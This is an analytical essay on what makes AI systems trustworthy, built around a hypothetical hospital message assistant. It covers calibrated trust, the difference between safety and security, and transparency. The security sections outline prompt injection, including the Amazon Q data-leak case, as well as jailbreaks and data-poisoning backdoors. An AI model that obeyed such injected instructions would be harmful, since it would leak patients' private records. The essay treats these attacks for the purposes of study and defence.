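# Security, safety and transparency as joint foundations of trust in AI systems

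## Trust, trustworthiness and what is being trusted

"Trustworthy AI" is the usual term in policy and engineering for artificial intelligence that people have good reason to depend on. A European Commission expert group used the phrase in the title of its 2019 ethics guidelines, and standards bodies, companies and research laboratories have drawn up their own lists of the properties such a system needs. Three properties recur on these lists: security (the system withstands attacks), safety (it does not cause unacceptable harm) and transparency (the right people can get accurate information about it). In many frameworks, a system that lacks any one of the three does not deserve trust, however well it does on the others. Whether that is right depends first on what trust is and on what a person trusts when they trust an AI system.

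A hypothetical hospital network has put an AI assistant on its patient message line. The assistant reads 200,000 messages a day, drafts replies for staff to send, and books appointments by itself. The hospital downloaded a model that another organisation had published, rather than training one, and added its own instructions, some filters and a connection to the appointment calendar. The model is the neural network and its weights, the numbers that training produces. Before release, the assistant passed a test of 3,000 messages, about as many as it now receives every 22 minutes.

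For this assistant, security would mean that an outsider cannot use a malicious message or a tampered copy of the model to read patients' records, alter bookings or shut down the service. Safety would mean that its drafts and bookings do not cause patients unacceptable harm, for instance by offering a routine appointment next month to someone who describes the signs of a heart attack. Transparency would mean that nurses, patients, managers and regulators can each get accurate information they can use about what the assistant runs on, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail.

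### An attitude and a property

Psychologists mostly use a definition of trust that predates current AI systems. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people in organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extends the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It argues that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when the machine is too complex, or its circumstances too unpredictable, for anyone to understand it completely.

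Risk is essential to both definitions. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) concludes that there is no trust without risk. A loan officer trusts credit-scoring software only if a wrong score would be costly and the officer knows that a wrong score is possible. On this view, experiments that ask volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the underlying point in her 2002 Reith Lectures: "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust."

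Trust is a person's or an organisation's willingness to rely on a system when failure would cause them some loss. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system that would justify such reliance for a given use. The two are easy to confuse in practice, partly because the research literature does not separate them consistently. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that many psychologists use "trustworthiness" for what people perceive in a system, and that common questionnaires mix items about the system's reliability with items about the respondent's attitude. Behaviour can also differ from reported trust. Some people say they trust a system but never use it. In one cross-cultural preprint that the paper describes, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their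 judgements by similar amounts on advice from either.

A survey showing that nurses like the hospital's assistant is evidence of the nurses' attitudes, not of whether the assistant is trustworthy. O'Neill makes this complaint about opinion polls in general in *What makes a Good Auditor?* Pollsters can easily establish whom the public trusts, but establishing who is trustworthy is much harder, because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are. Nobody can infer trustworthiness from public trust, since even a large number of people can be wrong.

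### Trusting too much and too little

O'Neill's examples of the two errors come from finance and medicine. Savers, including supposedly shrewd professionals, entrusted billions to Bernard Madoff, who stole the money. Some parents mistakenly believed that the MMR vaccine was more dangerous than measles, so they refused it and left their children exposed to the disease. For machines, Lee and See call the corresponding failures misuse, when people rely on automation in circumstances that break its critical assumptions, and disuse, when they reject capabilities it has. A nurse who approves drafts unread because the last few hundred were fine is on the way to misuse. A clinic that insists on answering every message by hand, and keeps patients waiting for replies the assistant would have drafted correctly, is an example of disuse. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues,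 2026) finds the same two problems where AI agents write software, with severe technical or social harm from trusting a bad agent and lost productivity from distrusting a good one.

A better goal is calibrated trust, which Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) define as a match between the trustworthiness that users perceive and the trustworthiness that the system has. More trust is therefore a poor goal in itself. O'Neill calls it "a stupid aim" in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* and would rather have more trust in the trustworthy and none in the rest. A hospital that campaigns to raise confidence in its AI assistant may be making things worse, and cannot know until it measures how good the assistant is.

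Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish trust by its cause. They call it warranted if the system's trustworthiness produces it, and unwarranted if something else does, such as the interface. A well-funded system tends to have both an attractive interface and an accurate model, but a user whose confidence comes from the interface would stay just as confident if the model were replaced with a worse one without their knowledge. They cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust the system, then handicap it or replace it with an oracle that always has the right answer, and measure trust again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability,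 and transparency research?* (2022) applies the same distinction to distrust, and counts unwarranted distrust as a failure alongside unwarranted trust.

Jacovi and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean "warranted", but the two are worth distinguishing because a level of trust can be right by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also allows that appropriate trust need not be warranted. Suppose the hospital's managers trust the assistant because it writes courteous, fluent English, and it happens to be good at the job. Their trust is calibrated but not warranted. Some months later, the hospital installs a new version of the model that writes just as courteously but gets medicine doses wrong more often. The managers' trust is now too high, but it doesn't fall because the writing they based it on hasn't changed. If they had based their trust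 on a running count of the assistant's errors, it would have fallen.

A correct overall level of trust does not ensure that people judge each piece of advice well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, case by case, and to act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system performs well on average but is merely complying. If 2% of the hospital's drafts were wrong, staff who approved them all would send out 4,000 wrong replies a day. Attempts to improve reliance have a discouraging record. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and by their count the interventions helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no explicit effect in six.

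### The objection that machines can only be relied on

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to apply the language of trust to AI. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. It identifies five components of trust between people. The person trusting has confidence in the other party, believes them competent, and is vulnerable to what they do. AI can satisfy these three. But trust also usually involves some belief about why the other party will do what is expected, and it brings the possibility of betrayal. Someone may be disappointed when a lift breaks down or a dog tears up the couch, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed.

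Ryan then considers three philosophical accounts of trust. On the affective account, the trusted party acts from goodwill and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. AI doesn't fit this account because it has no feelings. On the normative account, the trusted party has a commitment to honour and can properly be blamed for breaking it. AI doesn't fit this account either, because it cannot bear responsibility. That leaves the rational account, on which trust is a prediction about what the other party will do, but Ryan holds that this is only reliance. An example from the philosopher Nancy Potter illustrates the difference. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff decently because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct and plan around it, but they still have no reason to trust him.

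Several people have defended applying the word "trust" to AI. Simion and Kelp, as discussed in *Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn, 2026), base trustworthiness on obligations and don't require goodwill. On their view, an artefact's functions come from its designer's intentions and its history of working well, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do what those functions oblige it to do. Carter questions whether a thing without consciousness or intentions can have obligations, and Song and colleagues share this doubt. Everett and colleagues observe that people treat AI systems as social agents, whatever the correct analysis of trust, and participants in one preprint found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say, unlike "I trust the moon". Ryan could accept this and reply that the participants were making the mistake at issue.

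If Ryan is right, very little of the subject goes away. The hospital still has to decide whether to let the assistant book appointments, it still loses something if it decides badly, and the same facts about the assistant bear on the decision. Being willing to rely on a system when failure would do harm does not require goodwill from the system. The definition of trust given above therefore describes something real, and to that extent the dispute is about whether to call it trust or reliance.

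The disagreement is partly about a word, but Ryan also worries that calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility. If a car's decision software causes a crash, the manufacturer should not be able to claim as a defence that the software acted independently. Ryan does allow for trust in the people and organisations behind a technology, and discusses eBay, whose users rely on the website and trust the company. The hospital case is similar but involves one more organisation. Patients rely on the assistant, perhaps without knowing that it exists, and trust the hospital. The hospital in turn depends on the publisher of a model, with whom it may never have had any contact.

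*Ethics of AI in Medicine* goes further, holding that talk of trusting a medical AI is only a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. But an honest and conscientious hospital can still deploy a bad assistant, and investigating the hospital's honesty would not reveal the problem. Song and colleagues propose a more useful approach. They assess a network with four kinds of member, and set a minimum standard for each: the technology, its developers, the professionals who work with it, and the surrounding legal and social institutions. The network as a whole can then be trustworthy even if AI has no moral agency, provided that the technology is reliable and the people and institutions do their part.

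### A system, a task and a user

O'Neill says that a sensible person who was asked whether she trusts primary school teachers would reply, "To do what?" She would trust one teacher she knows to teach the reception class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Everett and colleagues argue that research on AI should likewise ask which system people trust to do what. They cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI, which produces text or images. The hospital's assistant is both a healthcare system and a generative one, so the survey averages are of little use for predicting how much patients would trust it.

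*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle et al., 2025), a scheme for scoring how well developers have characterised a system's trustworthiness, distinguishes three kinds of task. System tasks are those the AI system can perform, such as summarising, answering questions or generating ideas. The user's task is the work the user is trying to do. The target task is the particular use of the system's abilities that is meant to help with that work, and trustworthiness applies to this task. In the hospital, the nurse's task is to get each patient suitable care in time, and the target task is to draft replies and make bookings that serve this end. How much evidence a target task calls for depends on who is asking and why. The paper contrasts an analyst working on nuclear nonproliferation with a curious student, who might both ask the same system about nuclear science.

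The model is therefore only one part of what needs to be assessed. An AI system is a model together with the software, filters, tools, data connections and interface through which people use it. The weights that the hospital downloaded could also run a homework helper or a game. Suppose the model misreads "the 3rd" as "the 30th". In a chat window, the patient notices and corrects the error. If the assistant has access to the calendar, it puts the appointment off by almost four weeks, and the patient may not find out until arriving at the clinic. The weights and the error are the same in both cases. A good filter can instead prevent harm by stopping a bad draft before any nurse sees it. Test results from the model's publisher cannot cover either possibility, because the publisher never saw the hospital's calendar or filters.

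People can trust an AI system with more than one thing, even within a single task. Jacovi and colleagues describe all trust in AI as trust in a contract, an explicit or implicit understanding of what the system will do in a given context. Context matters because a medical classifier can do well on samples like those in its training data and poorly on samples whose features were rare there, even though the task looks the same. Jacovi and colleagues argue that broad trust is built from many contracts, each of which needs its own kind of evaluation. The hospital's patients expect correct replies and expect their messages to stay private. The 3,000 test messages may provide a good deal of evidence about the correctness of the replies, but they provide almost none about privacy unless some were written as attacks.

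This view of trustworthiness also makes the claim about security, safety and transparency harder to generalize. Aleti and colleagues doubt that any single dimension can guarantee trustworthiness, or that lacking one always rules it out. A student who asks the downloaded model to explain photosynthesis loses little if nobody has documented where its training data came from. The same gap could matter a great deal to the hospital, which would find it harder to judge which patients' messages the model is likely to misread.

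## How safety and security differ

If a hospital's AI assistant misreads "the 3rd" as "the 30th" and postpones a heart patient's appointment, engineers would call that a safety failure, because the patient is in danger even though nobody attacked the system. They would call it a security failure if an outsider got past the assistant's protections and tricked it into revealing the hidden instructions that the hospital wrote for it, even with no harm to patients. Aviation and nuclear power have long kept safety and security apart, with different experts and rules for each. People who work on AI disagree about where one ends and the other begins, and where they draw the line affects which failures they look for.

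### The standard definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definition of safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework the agency is now revising, calls a system safe if it does not, under defined conditions, lead to "a state in which human life, health ...".

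The phrase "defined conditions" means somebody has to write the conditions down. The assistant might be safe when a nurse checks every draft and unsafe when drafts go straight to patients. The definition also concerns danger, so a system can fail it without injuring anyone. If the assistant offers a routine appointment to a man with chest pain, it has endangered him, even if he ignores the reply and calls an ambulance. The cause makes no difference, since a software bug, a misunderstanding and an attack can all put a patient in the same danger.

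NIST describes an AI system as secure if it maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. These three properties come from ordinary computer security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) collects attacks on AI systems that break each property.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can access restricted information. Neural networks memorise some of their training data, and attackers have recovered large chunks of it word for word, even from commercial chatbots. If the hospital had trained its model further on old patient messages, those messages would be at risk too.

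Integrity means that the data stay free of unauthorised changes and the system does its intended job without tampering. An attacker who alters a small part of the training data can plant a backdoor, a forbidden behaviour that the model learns without its developer's knowledge. Attackers can also slightly change an input, such as an image, so that an unaltered model misclassifies it.

A system has availability if the people entitled to use it can do so when they need to. An attacker can flood the assistant with dummy requests, or send inputs that make each reply take as much time and energy as possible, until real patients get no answer.

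### Average loss and worst loss

Qi and colleagues compare the safety and security traditions by what each protects, what threats it assumes, how it frames the problem and how institutions govern it. Safety work protects the world from the system, for instance a pedestrian from a self-driving car, while security work protects the system from attackers. The two problems are often linked, as when an attacker breaks some property of the system and the system then misbehaves and hurts someone. Qi and colleagues therefore regard security as often a precondition of safety.

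Safety and security researchers also assume different threats. Safety researchers mostly study failures that nobody wanted, such as those that occur when a model faces situations unlike its training data, while security researchers assume an adversary who wants the failure. Qi and colleagues use this difference to defend alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The training reduces accidental harm, though it holds up badly against a determined attacker. Some critics conclude that it is worth little because users can get round it with jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training, but the success of jailbreaks doesn't disprove the reduction in accidental harm.

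The difference in framing is easiest to see in symbols. Let *s* be a system, *x* a situation it may meet, *p(x)* the probability of that situation in ordinary use, and *L(s, x)* the loss, meaning the amount of harm that results. Safety work looks for the system with the smallest expected loss:

minimise over *s*: Σ *p(x)* · *L(s, x)*, summed over all situations *x*

In security an adversary picks the situation. If *A* is the set of things the adversary is able to do, security work looks for the system whose worst loss is smallest:

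minimise over *s*: max *L(s, a)*, taken over all actions *a* in *A*

The second formula no longer includes probability. Qi and colleagues point out that if a failure happens by accident one time in a million, an attacker who knows how to trigger it may be able to cause it every time. At 200,000 messages a day, the hospital would see the accidental failure about once every five days, but an attacker could cause it at will.

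The two formulas can lead to different repairs. Suppose the assistant gets a dose wrong in one message out of 1,000, with a loss of 1 each time. Suppose also that one odd phrase, which turns up by chance in one message in a million, makes it reveal a patient's record, with a loss of 100. The expected loss per message is 0.001 from the doses plus 0.0001 from the phrase. If the hospital can make only one repair, halving the dose errors lowers the expected loss by 0.0005 per message and eliminating the phrase lowers it by 0.0001, so work on the doses is five times as effective by the first formula. But only eliminating the phrase lowers the worst loss, from 100 to 1. Both calculations are correct, and the hospital's choice should depend on whether it has reason to think somebody is looking for such a phrase.

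Each formula also depends on an input that mathematics cannot supply. The probabilities come from knowledge of ordinary use, and specifying them is one way to make the "defined conditions" in the ISO/IEC definition precise. The set *A* comes from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. A filter on incoming messages might lower the worst loss if *A* includes only patients typing into the message line, but it will not if *A* includes an employee who can replace the model's weights. A claim that a system is safe or secure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the conditions or the attackers, respectively.

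Safety and security researchers therefore treat evidence differently. According to Qi and colleagues, a single successful attack tailored to a defence badly damages its credibility, whereas a safety measure can earn credit by reducing average harm. The difference is smaller for the most serious accidents. Qi and colleagues accept that probability estimates can miss rare, extreme accidents, and they want worst-case harm to be limited where failure would be catastrophic.

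Older industries also govern safety and security separately. Aviation safety rules cover the condition of aircraft and the procedures for operating them, while aviation security covers passenger screening, cockpit doors and air police. American research funders have made the same division in AI. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on defences against adversaries under a separate programme.

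Qi and colleagues worry that a group that concentrates on either safety or security will neglect the other. They searched a 2023 technical report by Touvron and colleagues on a language model and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of attacks on AI. The distinction may also affect who is liable for harm. In the United States, a company that released a model without guardrails could be liable for what the model did. If the company had followed best practice and a user bypassed the guardrails, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues offer this argument cautiously, since the law on AI liability is unsettled.

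### Red Hat's vulnerabilities and hazards

Red Hat, which sells open-source software, approached the definitions with a practical problem in mind. Anyone can download a published model, but users who find a fault in it have no common procedure for reporting it. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) proposes procedures for two kinds of flaw, which it calls vulnerabilities and hazards.

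A vulnerability, in their definition, is a flaw in an AI system that results from an exploitable weakness and damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of some component. The word "system" is deliberate. A model may be able to produce unsafe images, but that ability doesn't create a vulnerability in an application that never requests images from it.

Red Hat defines a hazard as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. Any resulting harm can range from injury to biased decisions and violations of a group's social norms, and its severity can differ between groups. This definition differs somewhat from the ISO/IEC definition of safety. Under Red Hat's definition, unexpected behaviour can be a hazard even if it endangers no one, and dangerous behaviour may not be a hazard if the developer foresaw and declared it.

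Red Hat's account of security is also odd in one respect, because Sidhpurwala and colleagues count output that could cause widespread damage as a loss of confidentiality if the information is not generally available. A model that explained how to make an obscure poison would then have a security flaw, even if it revealed nobody's secret. Many people would call this misuse or a safety failure. Red Hat's losses of availability, by contrast, hardly concern the model, because the company regards most attacks that shut down a service as a matter for the surrounding software.

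### What changes and what stays the same

Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider vulnerabilities static and hazards dynamic. A vulnerability is present from the moment someone builds it in, even if it is discovered much later, whereas society's view of what is harmful changes, so output that was acceptable at release may not be so years later. Qi and colleagues seem to hold the opposite view. They describe accidental risks as fairly stable once identified, and security risks as constantly changing.

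Both could be right about the hospital's assistant. The hospital installs the model in January with a weakness in its weights that makes it obey instructions written in a certain style. The vulnerability is static in the sense that the weakness is the same in December, because nobody has altered the weights. But in June, somebody discovers the style and posts it online, which makes an attack that almost nobody could have carried out in May easy. This is the kind of change that Qi and colleagues have in mind.

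Throughout the year, patients ask about much the same medicines, and the assistant gets about one dose in 1,000 wrong. The risk is stable, as Qi and colleagues would expect. In September, medical authorities lower the maximum dose of a common painkiller. Replies that were correct in August are now dangerous, although the assistant's wording hasn't changed. Red Hat's point about hazards fits this case well, though its examples concern changing social norms more than medicine.

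The contradiction therefore mostly disappears. Red Hat compares a fixed flaw with a changing standard of harm, while Qi and colleagues compare attackers' methods, which change quickly, with the frequency of accidents, which tends to be stable. But Red Hat applies different tests to vulnerabilities and hazards. The model's tendency to recommend August's dose is as fixed in its weights as its susceptibility to a certain style of instruction. Many hazards would also be static if Red Hat judged them by the test it applies to vulnerabilities.

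Both generalisations have exceptions. Red Hat defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a system, so the hospital can create one without changing the model's weights, for instance by connecting the assistant to the calendar, which gives attackers a way to alter bookings. Qi and colleagues list among the standard problems of safety that real-world data tends to drift away from the training data. In an epidemic of a new disease, many patients' messages would describe symptoms the model has rarely seen, and last year's error rate would no longer be much use for predicting how often it makes mistakes.

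Whether a problem concerns safety or security doesn't determine how urgent it is. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat argue that vulnerabilities demand an immediate response, while hazards tend to be more long-term. But if a hospital's assistant tells people with chest pain to wait a month, the hospital should deal with that hazard today, and NIST gives its highest priority to safety risks that could cause death or serious injury. What changes over time is a better guide to the work required. A hospital can repair an unchanging flaw once, but it has to keep testing as attackers invent new methods, and it has to recheck answers that used to be right when medical advice changes.

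### Cases on the border

In prompt injection, an outsider places text in material that the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, someone might send the hospital a message containing a paragraph meant for the assistant rather than the staff, and the assistant might obey it and include another patient's record in its reply. Qi and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which Rehberger showed that prompt injection could make Amazon's business assistant, Q, produce links that sent a user's chat history to an attacker when the user clicked on them.

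Sidhpurwala and colleagues use prompt injection as an example of how the line between security and safety blurs. In the hospital example, though, the two terms apply at different moments. The security failure happens when the assistant obeys the outsider and gives away the record. A safety failure follows if a violent former partner learns from the record where the patient now lives. If the recipient deletes the record unread, there may be no safety failure.

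A leak without an attacker is harder to classify. For example, the assistant might confuse two patients with the same name and send one of them the other's test results. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. By that distinction, the mix-up would presumably be a safety failure. Under the ISO/IEC definition, however, safety concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment, which does not include embarrassment. The leak is not a security failure either if security means resisting attackers. It does fall under privacy, which NIST lists separately. A hospital that adopted the narrowest definitions of safety and security, and checked for nothing else, could miss it.

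People disagree more about jailbreaks with harmless results. For example, a patient might word a request so that the assistant breaks its rule against discussing anything except health and writes a limerick about the hospital car park. Critics of jailbreak research have argued that jailbreaks posed no real danger because the bomb-making instructions they produced were too naive to be useful in practice. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is itself a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure whatever the model then produces. They add that studying guardrails in this abstract way helps researchers prepare for more powerful models, whose answers could do more damage.

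The reply is persuasive in the hospital case, because the words that produced the limerick might also make the assistant drop its rule against discussing other patients. But it goes too far if every instruction counts as a guardrail. If the hospital had told the assistant to write formally, it would be silly to report a security failure each time a patient got it to use slang. How much a broken rule matters depends on what the rule was protecting, so even a security team has to consider harm when it decides what to fix first. Red Hat might not call the limerick a vulnerability. Its examples of lost integrity involve tampering with a model's data or weights, and the limerick fits more easily under hazards, as unexpected behaviour outside the assistant's scope.

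The curious user is a problem for any division between safety and security based on intent. Lin and colleagues explain their division with two ways of protecting a message. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which lets the receiver detect accidental corruption from random noise. A checksum does not stop a forger, who can change the text and compute a new checksum to match. Stopping a forger requires a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

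A teenager who types strange strings into the hospital's message line to see what will happen means no harm, but unlike noise, she is looking for inputs that make the system fail. Qi and colleagues put such users in a grey area and give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016.

When a hospital chooses how to defend its booking system, a user's motive matters less than whether she is searching for failures and learning from what she finds. If she discovers a string that cancels other people's bookings and shows it to her friends, last year's count of that string is no guide to how often it will arrive next week. The hospital should then consider the worst possible loss, even though nobody involved is malicious. If a confused patient types the same string once by accident, the hospital should include that case in its estimate of the average loss.

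In the opposite case, a user means harm but uses no trick. For example, a fraudster asks a chatbot for a letter that would persuade pensioners to hand over their savings, and the chatbot writes it. This is a safety failure because it endangers the pensioners' property, but on the usual definition it is not a security failure, because the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact. Lin and colleagues would still class much misuse of this kind as a security problem because it is deliberate. Qi and colleagues say that preventing malicious use takes both safety work, which trains the model to refuse, and security work, which protects the refusal from people who try to get round it.

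### Whether one property contains the other

Some people treat security as part of safety, or safety as part of security, instead of drawing a line between them. Qi and colleagues cite work by Hendrycks and others that places many security problems within safety, and an essay by Thacker that treats AI security as the larger category. Lin and colleagues point to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which counts preventing malicious use as part of safety.

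There is a good case for treating security as part of safety. The ISO/IEC definition of safety does not restrict the cause of a danger, and people mostly care about attacks because of the harm they do. Even the theft of a model's weights harms someone's property. In practice, though, people using a broad safety framework may overlook security. Qi and colleagues recount that the US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk-management framework for the safety of medical devices, yet in 2014 it had to issue guidance to get manufacturers to consider cybersecurity explicitly. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. The manufacturers may merely have applied a sound framework badly, but even that suggests that a broad idea of safety works better as a statement of the goal than as a list of things to check.

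The case for making security the larger category is weaker, because it requires treating every harmful mistake as a loss of integrity, on the ground that the system did not do its intended job. But integrity, as Qi and colleagues define it, also involves freedom from unauthorised manipulation, and nobody manipulated the assistant that read "the 3rd" as "the 30th". If that condition were dropped, security would mean the same as reliability, and security work would lose the worst-case reasoning about an adversary that makes it distinctive.

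Lin and colleagues try to distinguish safety from security, but their definitions don't fully separate the two. They define safety as the avoidance of unintended harmful outcomes, yet they describe a crash caused by a car hijacker as a safety failure, even though the hijacker may well have intended it. Their example is more convincing than their definition, since the passengers are in the same danger whether or not anyone intended the crash.

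It seems best to define safety and security so that they overlap. Safety covers unacceptable harm under stated conditions, whatever its cause, and security covers attacks on the system, whether or not they hurt anyone. A hospital can then count an attack that injures a patient as both a safety and a security incident, and still consider whether the harm was intentional when deciding which experts to call.

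### What the words change

Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for both safety and security. Qi and colleagues describe how this mattered when the United States considered sharing nuclear expertise with other countries. It could often share safety technology, but security information might expose weaknesses in its own protections, so negotiators had to specify which they meant, particularly in translation. Qi and colleagues expect similar trouble over AI. American negotiators might propose an "AI safety" agreement and intend it to cover attacks, which might surprise counterparts who are used to other fields keeping safety and security separate.

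When Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, its emphasis changed too. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) had put both safety and security within the remit of the institute, which tests advanced AI systems. The institute planned to evaluate whether AI could help malicious users, what harm AI might do to society (including biased output and psychological effects), how well safeguards worked, and whether people could lose control of a system.

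On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. In a statement to Parliament ten days later (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he argued that the new name better described what the team had always done.

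The evidence only partly supports Kyle's claim. Bias was on the 2023 list, though not central to it, and the government removed it. But Kyle also told Parliament that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with both. The Security Institute therefore kept one of the main subjects of AI safety, loss of control over a system, which can happen without an attacker. In December 2025 it also reported on how many people in Britain use chatbots for emotional support, a subject closer to the psychological effects on the 2023 list than to weapons or crime.

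The institute's new name also uses "security" in a different sense from NIST's. Most of the dangers in the announcement are crimes, like the fraudster's letter, and threats to the nation that people might carry out with AI. These can occur while the AI system's own confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact. A hospital would therefore be wrong to read "tested by the AI Security Institute" as a promise that outsiders could not extract its patients' records.

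On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists tasks for the center that include writing guidelines for the security of AI systems, testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. It does not list accidents in ordinary use. Carvao (2025) saw in the new name a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries. But the name and the tasks changed together, so the new name is better read as a sign of changed priorities than as their cause.

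After the British change, Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* had advised American policymakers not to waste time arguing over names, so long as their institute dealt with both misuse and the technical risks of the systems. It compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The American center's list of tasks includes a good deal of work on misuse and little on the systems' technical risks.

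The center has since changed its name again. President Trump ordered government agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and Dinner's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. By 12 October 2026, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) appeared, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. It still produces guidance. In a notice of 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

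A shared vocabulary is developing sooner for attacks than for accidents. On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote it. NIST (2026) hopes the draft will give people who assess AI security a common language, and is accepting comments until 18 December. The hospital could use the classification to describe the attack in which a hidden paragraph made its assistant leak a record, but not the assistant's mistake in moving an appointment to the 30th.

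## What transparency means and what it can show

A hospital's AI assistant moves a patient's appointment from the 3rd to the 30th, and she learns of the change when she arrives on the 3rd. She wants to know who moved it and how she can be seen sooner. A nurse wants to know which other bookings might be wrong, and an engineer wants to find the fault. If the assistant is transparent, each of them can get the accurate information they need about how its developers made it, how it works or how it behaves.

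### What happened, how and why

According to NIST, transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. More formally, NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output given its purpose.

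For the postponed appointment, a log could answer the first question by recording, for example, that the assistant read a certain message at 9:14 on Monday and changed the booking. The patient could learn from this that software made the change and that she did not ask for it. To answer "how", someone would have to trace the path through the network's weights from "the 3rd" to the number 30. This might help the model's publisher repair it, but it would be useless to a nurse. An answer to "why" might be that the assistant mistook the message for a request to reschedule and misread the date. The nurse could then search for other messages that mention dates in the same form.

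Disclosure means publishing information about a system, usually before anything has gone wrong. Unlike a log, which describes one event, a disclosure mostly describes the system in general, including its training data and test results. The main readers of disclosures are buyers, regulators and researchers.

NIST defines transparency by whether information about an AI system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, even if they do not know they are doing so. For example, a patient may think a nurse wrote the system's reply. Steinmetz and colleagues, in the maturity model led by Sandia National Laboratories, define transparency as a user's ability to understand and predict a system's performance, intent and reasoning. They group explainability and interpretability under transparency because all three help users form an accurate mental model of what the system will do.

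A system can be transparent under one definition but not the other. If the model's publisher posts a 200-page technical report, the information is available, but nurses who never open the report will predict the assistant's mistakes no better than before. NIST partly allows for this by adding that meaningful transparency suits the information to people's roles and knowledge. Conversely, a nurse who has corrected drafts for a year may know that the assistant has trouble with dates, although nobody has published anything about it. Steinmetz and colleagues would count her knowledge as transparency. But a patient who doesn't know that she is dealing with an AI has no mental model of it, so a definition centred on users' understanding can easily leave her out.

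The definitions also call for different measurements. An assessor can check availability by looking for documents, but has to study people to learn whether they understand a system. At the maturity model's lowest level, unexpected results are common and nobody can access the mechanism. At the second, users have a rough idea of how the system produces its output, and at the third their idea is approximate but faithful. The highest level requires an accurate mental model, and Steinmetz and colleagues hold that only tests with end users can establish it. The hospital could run such a test by showing nurses 50 patient messages and asking them to predict which ones the assistant will get wrong. Oddly, a training course for nurses would then make the assistant more transparent without changing the assistant.

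### Model cards and system cards

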